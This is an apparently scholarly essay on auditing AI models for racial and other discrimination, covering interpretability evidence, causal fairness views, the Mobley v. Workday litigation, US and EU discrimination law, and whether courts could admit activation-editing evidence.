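In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that a model becomes fairer when it represents race less. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe. They used explicit prompts to ask whether the model agreed with statements such as one linking "black" to a revolver, and implicit prompts to ask it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%.

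To investigate why, they patched activations for "black" and "white" from the smaller 8B versions into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model made "colour" the more likely answer, while those from the unaligned model favoured neither strongly. Replacing the aligned model's activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced bias on the implicit prompts from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced it to 42.4%.

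Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model's safeguards respond only when it represents race. The edits support this, but the training examples included statements about racial disparities, so they may have taught the model more than the meanings of two words. The aligned 8B model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its safeguards seem to have been weak in any case.

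People could also disagree about whether a model is racially biased if it treats "black" as a colour and pairs it with unpleasant words. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial, which depends on the audience. When they used names that signalled race, the large aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. These are word-pairing tasks, and the result may not carry over to hiring or lending. Still, an auditor who preferred the model that represented race less would have chosen the one with more biased pairings.

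### Who decides which uses are acceptable

Sensitive attributes have many legitimate uses in medicine. A diagnostic model should consider preeclampsia only for patients who could be pregnant, so it needs information about sex. If the same model gave less weight to women's reports of pain, it would also be using sex. Patching could show that sex affects both outputs, and might even find that the same components are involved, but judging that the first use is sound and the second is prejudiced requires medical knowledge.

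A model can also exaggerate a real difference. The one that Ahsan and colleagues tested made almost all its multiple sclerosis patients women. Some influence from a patient's sex is legitimate here, but nobody could determine how much by studying the network.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to assign the burden of proof. A sceptic objects to every route from the attribute to the decision unless given a reason to accept it. Someone with what they call the benevolent view accepts every route unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy. Two auditors could therefore agree on the causal diagram and still disagree about whether a route that nobody has classified is acceptable.

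Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, propose that experts classify variables as justified or unjustified. In their example, an employer's decisions differ by applicants' political beliefs. The employer may justify a difference that arises through community service, which is relevant to the job, but not one that arises through home address. They also suggest that a causal route is acceptable if at least one variable along it is justified. That seems too permissive. Suppose race affects where children live, which affects their schools and then their test scores. Accepting test scores as a qualification would then excuse the whole route, including the effect of race on where children live.

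Experts in medicine or hiring can say whether a variable predicts need or performance. Whether an applicant should be disadvantaged by having gone to a poor school is a different kind of question, and the people affected have as much claim to answer it as a statistician does. Zanna and colleagues recommend that the institution keep its final judgment separate from the technical analysis, with input from lawyers, auditors, affected people and experts in the field.

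### If different treatment is itself the wrong

Much of this doesn't matter on another view of fairness, which holds that people are entitled to decisions that don't depend on their race, whatever the consequences for group averages. On this view, a decision wrongs someone if the model would have decided differently given different information about their race. Binkyte and colleagues take this position on direct effects, which they say can never be justified.

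The adjusted hospital model shows the appeal of this view. A White patient might have a need of 8 but past spending of only 6 because the nearest hospital is far away. The model would refuse this patient and admit a Black patient with the same need and spending. The White patient could fairly object that race made the difference. The adjustment is right on average, but that hardly answers the objection, because this patient also had poor access to care.

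If using race to decide is itself unfair, as this view holds, then an experiment on a model's internals can show unfairness directly. The experiment needs the controls described in earlier sections, but it doesn't need a diagram of society. Internal evidence is especially useful when race isn't a separate input, because an auditor then has no single entry to swap. For example, the networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied received only photographs, and an experiment on their internals could reveal an adjustment for sex that would be hard to isolate by editing faces.

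One weakness of the view is that it does not count the spending-only model as unfair, even though the model refuses a Black patient who is as sick as the White patient it admits. Defenders can reply that the injustice lies in the health system, not in the model. That reply is consistent, but it is hard to excuse a hospital on those grounds if it knows about the gap and keeps using the model. The view also needs exceptions for cases such as the use of sex in diagnosis, and choosing those exceptions still requires deciding which uses are acceptable.

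In the hospital example, it would be better to measure illness or access to care directly. This would help the White patient who lives far from a hospital as well as the Black patient, and neither side would have reason to object. When no such measure exists, the hospital has to choose whether to treat patients with the same records alike or patients with the same needs alike, and it can't settle that choice by learning more about the network.

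### Matching the claim to the evidence

When an institution treats a causal explanation as a reason to act, Zanna and colleagues call the weight it carries "causal authority". Their principle of "causal humility" is that this weight shouldn't exceed the evidence. Under this principle, analysts should disclose the assumptions that matter, keep their conclusions open to challenge and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result. Institutions should match the strength of their claims and actions to the evidence.

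To illustrate, they applied three standard methods for inferring causal diagrams to the same US income data. The first showed several routes from sex to income. The second showed a direct route from sex but none from race. The third established only a route from marital status and left most of the others undetermined. An analyst who used only the second method could correctly report that it showed no route from race, but could not conclude that race has no effect on income. The data omit inherited wealth and unequal access to education, among other things.

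The paper proposes a Causal Card, a short six-part record that accompanies a fairness claim from the analysis to the decision. For the adjusted hospital model, a card might contain the following.

| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | Selecting patients for extra care; adding 2 points for Black patients makes scores reflect need equally well in both groups |
| Causal account | Poorer access lowers spending on Black patients by 2 at the same level of need |
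| Assumptions and omissions | Need is a legitimate basis for selection; income and distance to hospital are missing |
| Stability | The estimated spending gap depends on how the hospital measures need |
| Status of the claim | Sensitive to assumptions |
| Response | Use temporarily while developing a direct measure of illness, and review refusals of patients with poor access |

Each claim in an analysis has its own status. For the résumé experiment by Karvonen and Marks, "the edit closed the gap on these prompts" would be stable, while "the model favoured candidates because of their race" would be sensitive to assumptions about what the direction represents. Anyone who claimed that this was unfair would also have to state which definition of fairness they used and who had accepted it.

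Zanna and colleagues don't want institutions to wait for certainty, and they accept that a risk of serious discrimination may justify precautions before then. They haven't tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions, and have no general rule for which rival explanations a card should include. A vendor could list only weak rivals and call its claim stable, so outside auditors and affected people should be able to add others.

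## What discrimination law asks, and what internal evidence can answer

The seventh premise is that the effect is unlawful and that a court may hear the evidence for it. To show that the effect is unlawful, a plaintiff has to establish each element of a legal claim. An experiment on a network can help establish only some of these elements.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a useful test case for them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and none of them hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first to broadly target the algorithms behind such software.

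### Cause, motive and purpose

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to reject people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that this normally means but-for cause, which is a factor that would have changed the outcome if it alone had been different. A decision can have several but-for causes, so race need not be the only reason for it.

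A matched-pair audit applies this test to a model, and an expert could resubmit a plaintiff's application under a different name. Internal evidence is mainly useful when the signal of race or age can't be changed by itself. Mobley's résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. Replacing Morehouse with another college also changes a credential, and moving the graduation to 2015 removes twenty years of possible experience. Editing the model's representation of race or age could in principle leave the degree and experience unchanged. But the edit would have to affect only race or age, and Canby and colleagues found that kind of selectivity hard to achieve even for grammar.

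An ablation that has no effect on a rejection does not disprove but-for cause. The legal question concerns race as a whole, not one component of the model, and another component may still cause the same rejection.

Since 1991, Title VII has also let plaintiffs succeed by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but can still lose the case. Suppose a model takes one point off a candidate's score because of race, and the candidate was already four points below the threshold. The penalty would show up in an audit that recorded scores, and might show up in a natural-sized edit, but an audit that recorded only decisions would miss it. It is less clear whether a penalty inside a model counts as anybody's motive.

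Proving disparate treatment usually requires showing a discriminatory purpose as well as causation. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that favoured veterans for government jobs, although nearly all the state's veterans were men. To win, the plaintiff had to show that Massachusetts chose the law at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts make a similar distinction under Title VII.

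A policy that openly sorts people by a protected characteristic can be disparate treatment even without hostility. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. If internal evidence showed that a model sorts applicants by race, a plaintiff might argue that using the model is such a policy.

Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, doubt that this would work when a model recreates race from other data, because the Supreme Court defines racial classification so formally. They cite a 1991 case in which the Court treated a prosecutor's reason for excluding jurors as race-neutral, even though it could disproportionately exclude Latinos. That precedent fits a model that relies on postcodes, but it fits less well if the model infers each applicant's race and uses it in scoring, much as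 a manager might after guessing race from a name. The two models are hard to tell apart from their outputs alone, so internal evidence may add most to a disparate-treatment claim in this situation. The plaintiff would still have to connect the racial sorting to a person or company responsible for it.

### Why Mobley's intent claims failed

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects, but Judge Rita Lin replied that, under the precedents that bind her court, awareness of harm to a group is not enough to show intent. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, explains the dismissal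 by saying that an algorithm has no intent, but the court was considering the company's intent.

Some confusion may come from an earlier dismissal in January 2024. JD Supra's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* reports that the court noted gaps in Mobley's allegations about his qualifications and about disclosing his protected traits to Workday. He filled both gaps in his next complaint. In July, the district court accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly detect that he was Black and over forty from his degree, graduation year and work history.

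A probe could help a plaintiff with that last point. If a vendor objects that its tool had no information about an applicant's race, a probe that recovers race from the tool's activations would answer the objection, but it would not show that the tool penalised the applicant. The open models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from Morehouse, so even if Workday's tools infer race from the college, the direction of any effect would have to be tested on those tools.

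Judge Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore the intent claims if evidence of discriminatory intent emerges in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other.

### What a company's knowledge might change

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that intentionally supplies a tool it knows screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, while the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. She held that Workday could be an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

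The hypothetical suggests a distinction between knowing a tool's effects and knowing its criterion. Knowing that a tool selects fewer Black applicants is knowledge of an effect, which was not enough in Mobley's case. If an experiment on the tool's internals showed a vendor that race was a criterion, and that the tool marked applicants down for being Black, continuing to sell it would look more like a choice to discriminate. But the vendor in the hypothetical acted intentionally from the start, so the ruling doesn't establish that knowing the criterion is enough.

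Written comments about the finding could matter more than the finding itself. An email in which an executive decides to keep a racial penalty because a client likes the results would be direct evidence of purpose. An engineer's report that describes the penalty would show only that the company knew about it and since when.

Plaintiffs may have trouble obtaining such reports. Swisher describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. The court accepted Workday's account that lawyers had curated the data for legal advice and that nobody had disclosed it to a third party or regulator. The plaintiffs may still be able to get the underlying data. Swisher expects companies to respond by routing bias tests through their lawyers, and two law firms have already advised clients to do so. The same reasoning could cover a company's interpretability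 experiments.

### The elements of disparate impact

Disparate-impact claims don't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

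Disparate impact concerns differences in outcomes among real applicants, whereas a matched-pair audit compares altered copies of one application. A model that ignores names may still select few Black applicants because it gives higher scores for degrees from colleges that few of them attended. Even a model that scores Black-associated names slightly higher could select few Black applicants if the degrees affect the score more. Most of the experiments on race directions measure the effect of names, so they bear more directly on disparate treatment than on disparate impact.

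A common benchmark is the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same 11-point gap fails when the selection rates are 45% and 34% (a ratio of 0.76) but passes when they are 89% and 78% (0.88).

Workday argued that Mobley had not identified a specific practice, because its tools vary with each employer's preferences. The district court found that he had done enough by plausibly alleging that the tools share a component that discriminates. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs across many industries, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

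The common component became more important in May 2025, when the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The proposed group covers people who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday suggested that it could include hundreds of millions of people. The court described the AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and reasoned that its impact on older applicants could be proved with evidence common to the whole group. This was a preliminary ruling under a standard close to plausibility, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group after discovery.

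Internal evidence might help at that later stage. Suppose twenty employers use one model with different settings, and the age gap in its recommendations differs for each employer. If a natural-sized edit to the same representation of age changed recommendations for all twenty, the plaintiffs would have evidence of a common component. If the gaps depended on different parts of the model for different employers, Workday could argue that the claims belong in separate trials.

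Better interpretability could also make disparate impact claims harder to prove. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis. That rule fits a neural network that nobody can divide into meaningful parts. If researchers learned to separate the parts, an employer could argue that the plaintiff must prove which one causes the disparity.

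The most recent major ruling on proxies in the case came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the court let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. It also let one plaintiff pursue her claim that the tools screen people out using proxies for illness, such as medical leave. It dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because she had not asked permission to add it. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

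Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal. An experiment could test this claim about how the tools work. For example, a tool might treat a year out of work as missing experience or as a sign of illness. If employment gaps and explicit mentions of illness moved the activations along the same direction, and changes of a size that occurs naturally along that direction altered recommendations, it would be more likely that the tool treats the gap as a sign of illness. The plaintiffs' impact claim doesn't depend on the answer, because either way the tool can disproportionately exclude people who have been ill.

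### Whether existing impact law suits algorithms

Three 2026 essays in the *Stanford Law Review Online* disagree about how well this framework will work. Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, are the most optimistic. They argue that impact law is better suited to algorithms than to people, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, can be rerun under controlled conditions, and is a single process without a human manager's competing motives. A screening model is one identifiable practice, whereas in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), 1.5 million women could not sue together, partly because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion.

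On this view, a plaintiff doesn't need to know how a model works. Running it on a set of applicants and comparing the results by group is enough. Kim and Eisler argue that opacity mainly hurts the employer, who must later justify a practice that its own engineers can't explain. They think the real obstacle is a lack of information, since applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them and can see only their own result. They therefore want testers to be able to submit synthetic applications, employers to report outcomes by group, and regulators to have a right to audit.

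They seem right that the first stage of an impact claim doesn't require internal evidence. But a language model behaves less uniformly than they suggest. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only when the prompt included realistic details about the employer, so the practice under challenge has to include the prompt. This matters to a regulator who audits a vendor's model once and wants to know how it will behave for every customer, but not to a plaintiff who has an employer's actual results.

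Swisher thinks disparate impact law needs a new test. If a model combines a hundred features, the disparity may not come from any single one, and the employer can defend each as a legitimate predictor. He proposes that a classification be presumed discriminatory if its mutual information with a protected characteristic is too high. Researchers use the same measure on activations, but he applies it to the model's output. In his example, a tool recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits, well above a possible limit of 0.1 bits.

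The table shows how lenient that limit would be at selection rates other than the example's, by comparing it with the four-fifths rule for two groups of equal size.

| White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio of rates (fails below 0.80) | Mutual information (fails above 0.1 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| 68% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.78 | 0.009 |
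| 10% | 0% | 0 | 0.052 |

The tool in the last row recommends one in ten White applicants and no Black applicants. It would pass because most applicants of both races are not recommended, so one can infer little about an applicant's race from the result. Swisher says agencies could adjust the threshold over time and for different fields. They would have to set it far lower for selective jobs or make it depend on the selection rate.

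For a yes-or-no decision, mutual information depends only on the selection rates and the sizes of the groups. It measures unequal selection, but can't show whether the model infers race, relies on a proxy or uses a qualification that differs between groups. Swisher nevertheless argues that it captures proxy discrimination directly, and he considers whether a decision-maker "used" a protected characteristic the wrong question. His test avoids having to isolate one feature, but the court in Mobley's case had already accepted the use of screening tools as a specific practice. Applying the same limit to activations would be a mistake, because even a network with random weights can encode race.

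Banks and colleagues agree with Kim and Eisler that disparate impact is the main legal framework for addressing these disparities, but doubt that it will survive in its present form. They also expect accuracy to become a harder problem, because a model that has learned from real inequalities may become more accurate while its racial disparities grow. In the civil rights era, removing an arbitrary barrier often made selection both fairer and more accurate.

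### An edited model as the alternative

Employers will probably argue that a model's predictive accuracy makes using it a business necessity. Internal evidence could challenge that defence by showing that a disparity arises from something irrelevant to the job. A plaintiff might show that the model lowers applicants' scores for the names of certain colleges, even when it has full information about what they studied and how well they did. The model's average accuracy wouldn't explain why the employer needs that penalty.

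The plaintiff's last opportunity is to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Kim and Eisler point out that this has been nearly impossible when the decision rests on human judgment, because nobody can redesign how a manager thinks. For a model, a plaintiff can propose removing a feature, retraining on better data or substituting a simpler model, and then measure the result. They cite research on "model multiplicity", which means that many models can be about equally accurate at one task but may treat groups differently.

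A model with an edited race direction could be another candidate, and an inexpensive one because it needs no retraining. The edit by Karvonen and Marks closed most of the gap in Mistral Small 24B and hardly changed its score on a general-knowledge test. This result is promising but falls well short of what a plaintiff would need.

- The alternative has to serve the employer's needs, and a general-knowledge test doesn't measure how well a model picks good employees. The edit also made Mistral recommend noticeably fewer candidates.

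- The gap that closed was between names on identical résumés. The disparity among an employer's real applicants might remain, because it can also come from degrees, experience and location.

- An edit can fail when the format of the applications changes, as Nguyen and Tan's did.

A convincing test would run the original and edited models on the employer's past applications and compare selection rates and later job performance. There would be no performance data for applicants the employer rejected, including any the edited model would now recommend. To learn how such candidates would do, the employer could run a trial in which both models recommend candidates and it interviews people from each list.

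The plaintiff wouldn't have to prove why the edit works. An edit that removed some information about social class along with race could still be a less discriminatory alternative if it met the employer's needs. But the plaintiff does need access to the model's weights, or an order requiring someone else to run the test, because nobody can edit activations through an ordinary customer account.

### Whether the edit is itself discrimination

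An employer that adopts such an edit might face a claim from someone who loses an interview because of it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after White candidates outscored Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would be liable.

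Banks and colleagues consider an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and either retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They write that courts following *Ricci* could see either step as discrimination, but that the case can also be read more narrowly, because New Haven acted only after candidates had spent months preparing for the exam and taken it. Swisher is more confident that limits set at the design stage are lawful, since they constrain the system and don't give any individual a benefit or burden because of race.

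Title VII also specifically bans altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race. Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop employers from ranking candidates against others of the same race. If it covers AI screening scores, a rule like the one that added two points for Black patients in the hospital example would probably be illegal in hiring.

The midpoint edit is harder to classify. It applies one formula to everyone, but how far and which way it moves a candidate's activation along the race direction depends on where that activation starts. A challenger could say that the employer alters each score according to inferred race. The employer could answer that this part of the activation is the same for everyone after the edit, so the score depends less on race than before. The employer's description seems better when the edit removes a difference that names alone produce. The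 employer is then removing a racial criterion, which is hard to condemn even if one thinks the law should be colour-blind.

That defence is weaker if the direction also contains information about class or education, or if the employer chose the edit to produce a particular racial balance. The employer would then be changing how the model treats other characteristics in order to affect racial outcomes. Evidence about what a direction represents could therefore be important to an employer defending the edit, even though a plaintiff hardly needs it to propose one. A cautious employer would also make the edit before anyone applies and validate it against job performance, so that nobody loses a result they have already earned.

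### The federal position since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had earlier supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. The guidance on algorithms that the EEOC cited in supporting him has since been deleted.

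Banks and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rule for organisations that receive federal funds, and that in June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two opinions. In the first, the office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they create liability without regard to intent and pressure employers to make race-based decisions. In the second, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, creates no disparate-impact liability. Swisher adds that in January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts.

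The opinions don't bind courts, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, as Mobley's case shows, and state law may cover some of what federal agencies no longer pursue. Kim and Eisler cite an Illinois statute that makes using AI in employment a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect. Protection is less secure in lending. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, but federal enforcement under the credit statute now seems unlikely.

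Banks and colleagues worry most about the Supreme Court. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed the part of the Voting Rights Act that prohibits discriminatory results and shifted the focus to present-day intentional discrimination. The case concerned electoral districts and did not change Title VII, but Banks and colleagues fear that the same reasoning could lead the Court to strike down disparate-impact liability elsewhere, or to treat a disparity only as evidence of intent.

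That second outcome would make internal evidence more valuable. If a disparity mattered only as a sign of intentional discrimination, plaintiffs would want to show that a model was responding to race and not to qualifications that differ between groups. They would still need to prove that a person intended the discrimination, and Banks and colleagues expect the complexity of AI systems to make that very difficult.

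### European law

EU law also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, but neither requires intent. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. It generally can't justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements.

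It therefore matters whether a model uses a proxy or the characteristic itself. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and EFTA. The Court found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth alone doesn't determine ethnicity. Penalising a foreign degree would probably be treated as indirect discrimination, which can be justified. If internal evidence showed that the model inferred ethnic origin from the degree and penalised that origin, the claimant would have a better argument for direct discrimination, without having to prove intent.

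Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation, which must prove that it didn't discriminate. A matched-pair audit could supply those facts. An employer might then want to prove that its model doesn't use ethnic origin, but no single edit can establish that. The employer would do better to show that decisions don't change across many realistic signals of ethnic origin, or to identify the lawful reason for the difference.

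Claimants may still lack the facts they need to start a case. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a national court may count an employer's complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination.

Data protection law can also entitle people to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal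 data had been different. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

A circuit diagram or list of features would therefore be a poor explanation for an applicant, even if it were complete. The Court's suggestion is closer to an audit of one person's application, which might tell the applicant that the model refused them but would have accepted them with a longer employment history. Internal evidence could still help check whether such an explanation reflects what the model does. This is worth checking because models' own explanations can leave out factors that influenced their decisions, as Karvonen and Marks found.

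The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and it doesn't require the organisation to explain how the model works internally.

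Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right and most of the duties for recruitment and credit systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for those systems until December 2027 at the latest. Because the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, a delay could make it unclear when applicants can use it in practice. Applicants can already use the data protection right at issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which doesn't depend on that classification.

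## Whether a court could admit the evidence

The rest of the seventh premise is that a court may admit the evidence. Suppose a rejected applicant sues an employer for race discrimination in a US federal court. Her expert ran the employer's screening model on 4,000 past applications, half from Black and half from White applicants. The model rejected 70% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White ones. The expert then moved every activation to the midpoint along a direction computed from names. The rejection rates became 64% and 61%, so the gap fell from 10 percentage points to 3. The expert concludes in a report that "the model rejected applicants because of its race representation", and the employer asks the judge to exclude the report.

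### From relevance to sufficiency

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, even slightly. If the employer denies that its tool had any information about race, a probe that recovers race from the activations is relevant. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence, for example because an expert used an unreliable method or because the evidence would confuse jurors far more than it would help them. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

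Sufficiency concerns all of a party's evidence together. A judge might admit the probe result and a jury might believe it completely, but an applicant with no other evidence would still lose a disparate-treatment claim, because the result doesn't show that the model used race or that anyone intended it to.

The standards of proof also differ. In May 2026, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed stating two standards explicitly in Rule 104 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Evidence would be relevant if a jury could reasonably find that it makes a fact of consequence more or less probable. For most other questions of admissibility, the party offering the evidence would have to persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely than not true. The Supreme Court already requires this second standard. The expert's report easily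 meets the standard for relevance, so the employer will attack its reliability.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. In the summary by the law firm BLB&G (2026), the judge must also find it more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the court understand the evidence or find the facts;
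- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Federal judges assess the reliability of expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told them to examine the expert's reasoning themselves. Many courts had previously asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted a technique, and courts in some states still do. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic accountability, lists four of the factors the Court suggested: whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate, and its general acceptance. The Court also mentioned standards for carrying out the technique. These factors are only a guide, so a judge can admit evidence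 that does poorly on one of them.

The drafters of Rule 702 amended it in December 2023 because many courts had treated its requirements as questions about the weight of the evidence and left them to juries. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules* quotes one explanation for the mistake, which is that Rule 104(a) didn't state the standard of proof and *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote. Rule 702 now includes the words "more likely than not".

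The amendment also responded to experts who claim more than their methods support. In Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who was reviewing forensic testimony for the President's science advisers, asked the committee to "change a comma" in the rule so that it could attach guidance on forensic evidence. The reporter told him this wasn't possible, but the official note to the 2023 amendment tells forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their methods are subjective, according to JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*. An expert who carefully edits a model's internal representations and then writes that the model acted "because of its race representation" would similarly be claiming more than the method supports.

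### The expert's sentence under Rule 702

A machine-learning researcher is qualified to explain how an edit changed a network's output, but not to say which social facts are part of race or what Title VII means by "because of". Experts may give opinions on issues that the jury must decide, but judges usually exclude bare legal conclusions. Testimony worded like a legal conclusion might lead jurors to think that the expert had found unlawful discrimination, so a plain description of the experiment would be more helpful.

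The 4,000 applications are a good factual basis for claims about this employer. If the employer were a hospital hiring nurses, the information technology résumés in Karvonen and Marks's experiment would not be a good basis for claims about it. The texts that define the direction are also data. If the Black-associated names in them come from less educated families than the White-associated ones, the expert doesn't have enough data to call the direction "race".

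The *Daubert* factors give a mixed result on the method itself. The claim is testable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition that requires a valid explanation of a network to yield testable predictions, among other conditions. The expert could predict that the direction also responds to colleges and explicit statements of race, and that it has the same effect on applications not used to find it. The report would be stronger if these predictions were tested and proved correct.

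Researchers have published peer-reviewed work on patching and erasure, though there are fewer studies of race in hiring models, and they are more recent. Researchers generally accept that an edit can show an effect under the tested conditions, but they disagree about when it reveals the mechanism, as the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues shows. *A relationship and not a thing* warns that peer review and general acceptance can become significant barriers to expert evidence about algorithms. That seems a real risk for a plaintiff, because the model she is challenging may be newer than any published study of similar models.

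Standards are the weakest point. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool, but choose different defensible settings, would reach the same conclusion. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses in the task with Mary and John, trying 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software. Each circuit was then turned into a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

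Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit. The statements differed for 73.2% of random pairs of those combinations. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components concentrated in early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few components in late layers. With the most influential setting fixed (the measure used to evaluate circuits), 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they were in, 27% of pairs disagreed.

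These results come from one small model and one grammatical task, so they don't show how often such searches would disagree on a hiring model. Mahale also found that the circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so the searches did detect some structure in the model. But an opposing expert could use the study to argue that any claim to have identified a model's one true mechanism depends on the analyst's choices. Lin and Liu's finding that interpretability papers rarely disclose their identification assumptions would support the same argument.

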